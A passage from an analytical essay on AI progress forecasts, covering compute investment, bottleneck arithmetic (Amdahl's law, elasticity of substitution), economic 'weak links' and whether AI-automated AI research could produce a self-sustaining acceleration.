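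That cut is small compared with total spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720–740 billion over the full year. Computing power has been growing faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year. Dividing the 2.5-fold yearly growth in computing power by the 1.84-fold growth in spending suggests that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, though the two growth figures cover different buyers.

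*Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be a rise of about 60%, or less if the estimate covers more than the same four firms. If a dollar again buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, the total they buy would grow about 2.2x, so growth would slow only slightly.

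Raising the money is getting harder. The combined free cash flow (what is left after running costs and investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon fell to minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*. The market value of four large technology companies fell by about $900 billion after they reported their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) points out that even companies this profitable can no longer fund the investment from their own earnings. Google's parent Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by issuing shares, and Meta is looking for $95 billion.

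The demand for data centres is real, however. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year, and the company says it has more data-centre customers than it can serve. Elon Musk's SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027. Investors could still force a slowdown, but they had not done so by the end of 2026.

### The forecast with newer plans

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its spending plans since Whitfill and colleagues used them. Early in 2026 it expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models up to 2030, and its forecast of the cash it would burn by then had risen by about $111 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July presentation put spending on compute and infrastructure at $856 billion, though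 that figure may cover more than the earlier ones.

The time horizon in the model depends on research compute. The best yearly figures for this come from Briefly's *OpenAI doesn't expect to be profitable until at least 2030*, which reports that OpenAI projected spending of $121 billion in 2028, slightly more in 2029, and less in 2030. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend a little over $9 billion on training that year. If the 2025 and 2028 figures cover roughly the same things, spending grows 2.4x a year until 2028 and then levels off.

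With each dollar buying 1.4 times as much computing every year, research compute would grow 3.3x a year until 2028, the rate that goes with the time horizon doubling every 7 months. Once spending is flat, compute would grow only because computing gets cheaper, at 1.4x a year, and the time horizon would take about 25 months to double.

Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a 7-month doubling time brings the time horizon to a work-month in May 2028, before the slowdown, so the four-year delay to that milestone disappears. The time horizon would reach a work-year in mid-2030 if the trend continued, or in early 2034 if growth slowed at the end of 2028. It would take longer still if OpenAI does cut research spending in 2030.

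The July total is 43% higher than the $600 billion target that OpenAI gave investors in February. If the company spent 43% more on research compute every year, its time horizon would be about half a doubling longer. It would reach one work-year only about a year sooner, because the extra spending would not change the growth rate after 2028.

Plans for 2029 and 2030 are also weak evidence of what OpenAI will do. Early in 2026, the company expected to burn $25 billion in cash that year. By December it expected to burn $45 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It is also trying to raise $20 billion from investors instead of the $30 billion it first wanted, cash.ch's *Presse* (2026) reports, though it still had over $100 billion in liquid funds at the end of September. Its signed contracts extend further than its research plan. Analysts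 at Bernstein expect yearly spending under those contracts to peak at $184 billion in 2031, according to 杨 (2026), in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Some of the compute it buys will serve customers, but OpenAI could move more of it to research if it thought the results were worth the lost revenue.

The dates also depend on which METR slope continues until the slowdown. With a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon reaches a work-year in September 2028, while OpenAI's research spending is still rising steeply. In that case, a slowdown at the end of 2028 would delay neither milestone.

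## How much can a bottleneck slow progress?

Slower growth in compute would harm AI research less if researchers could compensate with, for example, more people or better-chosen experiments. How much they can compensate depends partly on arithmetic. The simplest case is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about jobs whose parts are all necessary.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, and a new tool makes 90 of those hours' work 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.9 hours and the rest still takes 10, so the job takes 10.9 hours and is 9.2 times faster. Even an infinitely fast tool would leave the 10 hours, so the job can never become more than 10 times faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster,

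speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

which stays below 1/(1 − p) however large s is.

Efficiency works the same way. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, pre-training and reinforcement learning, and their compute costs add up to the total. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, the overall efficiency A follows from

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

When the two processes start out equal, a tenfold gain in A₁ makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient, and an unlimited gain only doubles its efficiency. After the tenfold gain, the other process uses 91% of the compute. Another tenfold gain in A₁ would then make the whole only 9% more efficient, while the same gain in A₂ would make it 5.5 times as efficient.

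A bottleneck can slow overall progress even if each process keeps improving at a constant rate. Suppose A₁ improves 3x a year and A₂ improves 1.5x a year. Overall efficiency doubles in the first year but improves by only 1.55x in the fifth, because the process that improves more slowly uses nearly all the compute by then. Extending the first year's doubling would predict a 32-fold gain after five years, but the actual gain would be 15-fold.

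### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs substitutes if a firm can easily use more of one in place of the other, and complements if it needs both. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a firm can switch between them. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, the firm uses σ% more of it relative to the other. The inputs count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

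For AI research, let K be experimental compute and L research labour. If both matter equally at the start, a standard formula for the combined research effort F is

F = (½ · K^r + ½ · L^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is ½, r is −1 and the formula gives the same results as the two-process example. The table shows how F changes when labour grows and compute stays the same.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
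|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2x |
| 0.75 | 2.5x | 8x |
| 1 | 3.2x | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3x | No limit |

A scarce input sets a limit only if σ is below 1. If σ is just below 1, the limit is too high to matter much. When σ is 0.9, for example, the limit is 512x.

### Researchers and experiments

The price of compute has fallen steeply compared with researchers' pay. If the two are substitutes, AI companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this in data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated research compute K, number of staff H, average pay w and the price of compute r, then fitted

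log(K/H) = σ · log(w/r) + constant

This gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and researchers look like strong substitutes. With the equal weights used in the table, ten times as many researchers would multiply research effort by 4.6 without any new chips.

But larger models may need larger experiments. In another version of the model, Whitfill and Wu assume that what researchers need is experiments close to the size of the company's biggest training runs. The number they can run is

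E = x · K / K_train

where K_train is training compute and x measures how much they save by testing ideas on smaller models. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Although chips got cheaper, training runs grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than pay. In this version σ came out at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

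The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-size experiments therefore never changes in their data, which makes it very hard to estimate how companies respond when it does. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of nine for OpenAI that year. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would.

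The finding that compute and researchers are substitutes is not very robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as similar, but a σ below 1 means that compute and researchers are complements. This might not matter much in practice, because with equal weights the limit at 0.89 would be more than 300x.

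The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. The evidence is mixed. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, but Muon came out of the NanoGPT contest, and developers of much larger models now use it.

Erdil argues that far more thinking would achieve little without more experimental compute and data, which amounts to saying that σ is well below 1. Real-world data is perhaps the hardest of these inputs to replace with thinking. A company that wants to know whether its AI gave good business advice may have to wait months to see how the business does, however many AI researchers the company has. Cunningham and colleagues also list human labour, training compute and the compute that runs AI researchers as possible bottlenecks. They mention a counterargument to Erdil's point about data, that most algorithmic progress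 lets companies get more out of the data they already have. If so, better algorithms can partly substitute for data.

### A research project with many tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends the arithmetic from two inputs to all the tasks in a research project. (He is not the Charles Jones whose equation for new ideas Whitfill and colleagues used.) In his model, people can do every task and machines can do some of them. A research group divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

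In his main example, σ is ½ and a third of the budget goes on machines, roughly the share of US research spending that doesn't go on labour. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, only the other two-thirds of the work would limit the project's speed, so progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The group could then move its machine budget to the remaining tasks, which would speed progress up by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 2.25. The table gives the limits for other cases, all with infinitely productive machines.

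| What AI improves | Greatest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do (the rest need equipment such as microscopes) | 1.44x |
| All the tasks machines already do | 2.25x |
| The same, plus 25% of researchers' tasks | 4x |
| The same, plus 50% of researchers' tasks | 9x |
| The same, plus 90% of researchers' tasks | 225x |

The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does them. However good AI is, it can't make progress ten times as fast unless it takes over roughly half of the researchers' tasks. If it takes over 60%, machines have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but if it takes over 80%, 10 times is enough.

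Salaries at AI companies make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If AI did all the work those salaries pay for, perfectly and for free, and σ were ½, a company with a fixed budget could make progress at most 2.25 times as fast. This limit depends heavily on σ, and would be 3.4 times if σ were ⅔.

Jones has some evidence for ½. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated how team members' contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields, and the typical result was close to ½. But they studied differences between people, and machines may combine with people differently. He also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly that much. This is good evidence that a huge improvement in one narrow task does little by itself, but much weaker evidence about AI that improves at most tasks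 at once.

### The argument over *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project forecast far larger speedups. It first estimated how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI or additional compute. Its median estimates were 3.4 years from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, 19 more years to a superintelligent AI researcher, and 95 more to superintelligence in every field. It then estimated how much AI would speed up the work at each milestone. Even if each speedup stayed constant until the next milestone, the total of about 117 years would shrink to less than two.

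In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman objects that speedups this large are possible only if slow tasks make up almost none of the work. The last column of the table follows from Amdahl's law.

| Milestone | Expected speedup of AI research | Most of the original work that could stay at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 4% |
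| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000x | 0.05% |

AI research includes running experiments, cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. Newman imagines 200 such activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 190 of them and no help with the other ten, at least 1% of the work stays at human speed, so research overall can't become more than 100 times faster.

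The forecasters had anticipated this objection. Suppose that running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up. Progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments, because researchers would learn more from each one. Progress here is the number of experiments multiplied by the value of each, so raising their value can increase progress without a fixed limit. Newman replies that AI research involves too many different activities for all of them to combine by simple multiplication.

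A commenter on Newman's post made a better objection. *AI 2027* defines a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the whole job of the best human researcher much faster, so no part of the job is left at human speed. Even if such an AI were only as good as people at the ten awkward activities, it would do them 30 times as fast, and the limit would rise from 100x to 3,000x. Newman accepted that his use of Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones.

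He still doubts the forecast, but for a different reason. An AI counts as a superhuman researcher only once it has no serious gaps in its abilities, and he thinks closing the last gaps could take much longer than the forecasters assume. The slow activities would then delay the milestone instead of limiting the speedup after it.

### Ways around a bottleneck

Researchers can move to whichever part of the work is slowing progress. In the two-process example, once the first process is ten times as efficient, a 10% improvement in the second saves ten times as much compute as a 10% improvement in the first, so a sensible company moves its researchers to the second. Benjamin Jones's model already allows for this, which is why his limit is 2.25x rather than 1.5x. But moving people helps only if more work can speed up the slow part. For example, a thousand extra researchers can't make a training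 run finish sooner if the chips it needs haven't been built.

One input can also partly replace another. The same commenter guesses that the best employees of AI companies get ten times as much out of a given amount of compute as the typical employee. An AI that surpassed the best employees by twice that gap would get 100 times as much out of it as they do. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this would multiply x by 100, which has the same effect as having 100 times the experimental compute. Nobody has measured this skill well enough to say whether it can go that high, a doubt the commenter also raises. But it could be the most important factor in whether compute limits AI research.

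The reply that past trends already include bottlenecks has held up well. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters says in the comments that his median date for AGI moved from around 2060 to about 2031 in three years. He had underestimated both benchmark scores and real-world effects, and giving more weight to unforeseen obstacles would have made his earlier forecast worse.

Extrapolating from past trends fails for new constraints, such as a slowdown in the growth of compute, and for old ones that used to be too small to notice. Suppose a job takes 100 hours. One of those hours is a step that never gets faster, and the time for everything else halves every year. For the first four years, the total falls by 46–50% a year, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart. In the seventh year it falls by 30%, and in the tenth by 8%. Someone with only the first four years of data would have had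 little reason to worry about the slow step.

Human judgement could be such a step in AI research. If an experiment takes a researcher a week to program and run, an hour spent deciding what to try next is a small part of the total time. If AI does the rest in ten minutes, that hour becomes most of the total. METR found that models are weaker at work requiring judgement, which makes this a real possibility, though AI may learn to make those decisions too.

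### Weak links in the economy

Forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly economic growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to "weak links", the economists' term for tasks that hold back everything else.

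Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out how much weak links matter. (This is Charles Jones.) Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. GDP then rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks in the whole economy. Software is about 2% of GDP. They assume that all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for a third.

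| σ | GDP after AI perfects software | GDP after AI perfects all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007x | 1.14x |
| 0.5 | 1.02x | 1.5x |
| 0.75 | 1.06x | 3.38x |
| 1 | No limit | No limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, perfecting all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth, because the economy would have unlimited legal advice and accounting but no more nurses or electricians than before.

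That calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining jobs and raised output there by half, GDP would rise by nearly 80%. Spread over ten years, the gain would add about 2 percentage points to yearly growth in the first version and about 6 in the second. With ordinary growth of 2% on top, neither would reach 10% a year.

Growth could keep accelerating if AI and robots took over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti simulate this, including the automation of research, and describe their numbers as preliminary. The outcome depends mostly on how fast machines improve. In US business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If that continues, economic growth rises only to about 2.5% by 2075. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. If the whole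 economy behaved like the computer industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. In the simulation, income would then become infinite before 2060, unless only people could do some essential tasks.

Tasks that only people can do can limit growth even if there are few of them. If people always have to do 5% of tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, infinite productivity at the other 95% makes the economy only about 3.6 times as large. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of such tasks include running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly person with dementia through a confused night.

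Jones and Tonetti's historical figures are shaky because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If automation was half as fast as its answers suggest, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. They are also extrapolating from decades in which no machine could do general intellectual work. Their growth forecast could be too pessimistic if such a machine is built, just as a forecast of AI progress can be too optimistic if a new kind of bottleneck appears.

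Some economic models with bottlenecks still give fast growth. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of useful tasks, though growth above 30% requires AI to automate 50–70% of them. Epoch AI was surprised that so little automation was enough. Jones and Tonetti's formula, applied to 30% of the economy with a σ of 0.3, gives a one-time gain of about 17%, which is less than one year's growth in Epoch AI's model. This is partly because the formula leaves out new investment and the movement of workers.

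Benjamin Jones adds that bottlenecks can slow economic growth at two stages. They limit how much AI speeds up research in any one field, and the fields that advance slowly then limit the economy as a whole, because people need more than cheap software. Health is similar, since a cure for cancer doesn't help someone with heart failure.

### Powerful AI soon and fast growth late

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas write that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider economic growth above 10% a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable forecast. They are answering people such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10–15%, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the same company, who advises people to plan for an economy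 that doubles in a year during the 2030s.

The two halves of their view are consistent because they concern different milestones. If AI could do everything a remote worker does by 2028, that would confirm the AI Futures Project's forecast for white-collar work. But by Jones and Tonetti's arithmetic, it could still add only a few percentage points to yearly growth, and only once firms had adopted it. Growth would take off when machines could also do most of the physical and personal work, perhaps decades later. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the large gains must wait until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

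A 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues separated the speed of AI progress from its effect on growth by asking people to forecast growth if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid up to 2030. The survey covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*, an article in an investment newsletter. With moderate progress, the typical forecast was that AI would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to yearly growth. Even with rapid progress, only the AI experts expected growth of more than 4% a year. But Chivers (2026) reports in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* that growth in the fastest scenarios could reach levels not seen since the Second World War.

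The economists' forecasts vary with how much work they assume AI will do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives three scenarios up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Moll and Imas point out that growth reaches double digits only in the most extreme. Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one on weak links, so economists can accept that weak links exist and still make different forecasts.

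AI's effect on the economy has been small so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find little sign of AI in overall US productivity. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. People who expect a sudden takeoff in 2030 and people who expect decades of slow growth would both have predicted this, so it is very weak evidence for either view.

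Weak links delay AI's benefits, but they may bring some of its dangers forward. An economy needs nearly all of its links to improve before it grows much faster, while an attacker needs to break only one. Charles Jones points out that someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A forecaster could therefore reasonably expect AI to cause serious harm many years before it makes the economy grow much faster.

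## Can AI that does AI research speed up the trend?

Bottlenecks limit how much any one AI system can speed up research. But researchers also use AI to find better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable, and that AI may speed up research more than the last one did. Feedback like this is common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips.

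Cunningham and colleagues show that even if AI did all AI research, progress could still slow down if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. The mathematician I. J. Good had written in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask when the feedback from AI improving AI would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. They avoid the more common term "recursive self-improvement" because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to AI that improves itself without people.

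### When feedback sustains itself

Suppose researchers make training 1% more efficient and use the gain to train a better model. How much this helps them find further improvements depends on three elasticities:

- ε_C is the percentage by which AI's ability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
- ε_R is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI's ability rises by 1%. Research effort combines people, AI systems and experiments into one total.
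- r, the return to research, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%.

Multiplying them gives the further gain in efficiency that the original 1% brings back. Progress accelerates by itself if that gain is larger than the one that produced it:

r · ε_R · ε_C > 1

The condition follows from the idea production function. With research effort R, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency A is

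g_A = θ · R^λ / A^β

If people and compute stay fixed, R rises only because AI gets better, so it is proportional to A^(ε_R · ε_C). Substituting this gives

g_A ∝ A^(λ · ε_R · ε_C − β)

The growth rate rises with A if the exponent is positive, that is, if r · ε_R · ε_C > 1, where r = λ/β is the return to research.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's Forethought report *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the possible outcomes with a toy example. AI researchers run on a fixed set of chips, and each writes one paper a month. Each time their papers double the efficiency of AI software, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The example starts with one AI researcher, and the first doubling takes two papers. The outcome depends on how many papers the later doublings take.

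| Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18, … | 2, 3, 4.5, … | Progress fades |
| 2, 4, 8, … | 2, 2, 2, … | Progress stays steady |
| 2, 3, 4.5, … | 2, 1.5, 1.1, … | Progress accelerates |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, so progress accelerates only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty. The times in the bottom row never add up to more than 8 months, so efficiency would become infinite by then if physical limits didn't stop a real system first. Doubling the efficiency doubles research effort in this example, so ε_R · ε_C is 1 and whether progress accelerates depends only on the return to research. That return is 0.63 when progress fades, 1 when it stays steady and 1.71 when it accelerates.

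Progress can be fast even while it is slowing. Suppose AI takes over all AI research, the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, and the return to research is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, so whether progress is slowing or accelerating might matter little to someone worried about the first year.

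### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%.

The 15% is the extra research effort needed to raise a model's score by one point. In Epoch AI's data, a model trained with 2.72 times as much compute (the base of natural logarithms) scores about 6.5 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so one point takes about 1/6.5, or 15%, more efficiency. They then estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency was growing about 3x a year according to Ho's 2024 paper, and staff numbers and compute for experiments were also growing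 about 3x a year, so the return is about 1. Getting 15% more efficiency therefore takes 15% more research effort, and a model that scores one point higher has to supply that much to produce the next point.

The 9% comes from comparing two dates. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its programming tool, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI wasn't yet making engineers more productive then, since an influential study had found that it made them less productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the estimate works out to a factor of 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9%, per point.

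Both figures are very uncertain. Staff gave the fourfold estimate themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. It also covers people's tasks, while research also needs compute. If labour counts for a third of research effort and compute doesn't change, quadrupling what people get done raises research effort only 1.6 times, or 3% per point.

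The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is also in dispute. The table shows the threshold for other estimates, assuming research effort grew 3x a year in every case.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1x (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3x (Ho's 2024 paper) | 1 | 15% |
| 6x (Ho and colleagues) | 1.6 | 9% |
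| 10x (Ho's 2026 guess) | 2.1 | 7% |

With Ho's latest guess, AI progress would already be past the threshold at 9% per point. But research effort has probably been growing faster than 3x as well, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been 1% or less at the start. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

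Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate ε_R. Suppose a company can get the same research from a few very capable AI researchers or from a larger number of weaker ones. An older study of this trade-off implies that one ECI point is worth 15–30% more AI researchers. If the company divides its budget sensibly, 1% more AI researchers raises research effort by 1% multiplied by their share of the budget. For an extra point to raise research effort by 15%, running AI researchers would have to take up half the research budget at 30% per point, or all of it at 15% per point. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

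*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that more workers can't always make up for less ability. Otherwise, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much research it does with a given amount of compute. A model that takes over a task only people could do before might therefore be worth far more than 30% more copies of the old model.

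### A steeper line without an explosion

Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect on the trend. With a return to research of 1 and a gain of 9% per point, the product r · ε_R · ε_C is about 0.6. A 1% gain in efficiency then brings back 0.6%, which brings back 0.36%, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5

So if people and compute kept growing at their old rates, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow 2.5 times as fast as it would without AI's help. On a logarithmic chart, the line would become steeper and then straight again. With a product of 0.9, efficiency would grow ten times as fast, but progress would still slow if outside inputs stopped growing.

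It would also be hard to tell from a chart when AI crosses the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related condition and adds a delay τ, the time it takes for an improvement to reach the next model and speed up research there. If each gain brings back R times as much, the extra progress can't grow faster than

ln(R) / τ

however many researchers and chips a company has. With R at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the extra progress takes at least 1.9 years to double. Progress could therefore be accelerating by itself for a year or more before anyone could see it in benchmark scores. And very fast progress might only mean that companies are spending more.

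### Narrow and temporary accelerations

The feedback needs only the skills that help with AI research. Many of these are easy to check, because a computer can measure whether a change makes training faster. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" abilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which affect the economy. AI might keep getting better at writing training code while its ability to run a sales team improves no faster than before, perhaps because business skills depend on data that companies can only collect slowly.

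They think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, also questions the common view that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates AI research. He points out that companies used to aim for general intelligence but have recently concentrated on coding and AI research. Progress could still spread, because an AI that was excellent only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while people use it. Such an algorithm would help with almost every kind of work.

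An acceleration can also be temporary, because AI is likely to help with some parts of training more than others. Suppose training requires two processes, its total compute is the sum of what each uses, and AI improves only one of them. When the two are equally efficient, a 1% gain in the process AI improves raises overall efficiency by 0.5%. Once that process is ten times as efficient as the other, the same gain raises overall efficiency by only 0.09%. If the product r · ε_R · ε_C was 1.2 at the start, it would by then have fallen to about 0.2, and the acceleration would have ended long before.

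Some improvements also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. METR found that AI agents in the NanoGPT speedrun made few further improvements once a run had cost a few thousand dollars.

A lack of training compute could end the acceleration too. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains from better algorithms appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which

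ability = min(A, T) · T

where T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms do nothing until the company gets more chips. But they also suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they had more compute to use every year. If compute stopped growing, AI researchers could look for algorithms that make the most of small runs, as university groups already do.

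### If AI did all the research

Forethought looks at what would happen after AI has taken over all AI research, with no growth in computer hardware. It uses estimates of the return to research by Epoch AI, which measured research effort by the number of researchers in each field:

| Field | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
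| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles known as Boolean satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition and says early results for language models were at least as high. It concludes that the return is probably above 1, which would make software progress accelerate until it approached physical limits.

These figures may be too high because compute for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If the extra compute produced some of the progress, the researchers produced less of it than the estimates assume. Cunningham and colleagues count compute as part of research effort and get a return of about 1, which puts fully automated research on the borderline. Forethought accepts that fixed compute would limit experiments and that training runs take months, but argues that better algorithms would reduce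 the compute and time that both need. Whether that is enough depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute, which the data don't show.

It is also uncertain how many human researchers' work AI could do. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the compute needed to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number of copies would rise to many millions within a few years. But the first AI able to do all the work of AI research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people. More efficient software would later reduce the computation needed to match an expert.

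*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the rest of the economy too. In this model, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Feedback that is too weak to sustain an acceleration within any one field can then be strong enough across all of them. Suppose a 1% gain in software leads to further gains of 0.8% in software and 0.3% in chip design, and a 1% gain in chip design leads to further gains of 0.8% in chip design and 0.3% in software. Neither field could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.8% is less than the original 1%, but together the further gains add up to 1.1%. Burtsev gets the same result for AI companies that learn from each other's work.

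Davidson and colleagues run a simulation based on recent trends in AI. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They say bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The studies differ mainly in what they assume AI can already do:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Forethought | Davidson and colleagues |
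|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in software research | What it contributed up to mid-2026 | All of it | All of it |
| Resources for research | Fixed | Fixed hardware | Grow with the economy |
| AI's part in other sectors | Left out | Left out | 5% of the work |
| Result | Feedback at roughly 0.6 of the threshold | Progress probably accelerates | Infinite growth within six years |

So feedback that is too weak in 2026 is consistent with an explosion after full automation, because the elasticity ε_R changes along the way. Basil Halperin co-wrote both the first and the last of these papers. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and they expect ε_R to keep rising. The six years begin only once AI can do all software research, so a forecaster still needs a date for that.

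### Evidence from inside the companies

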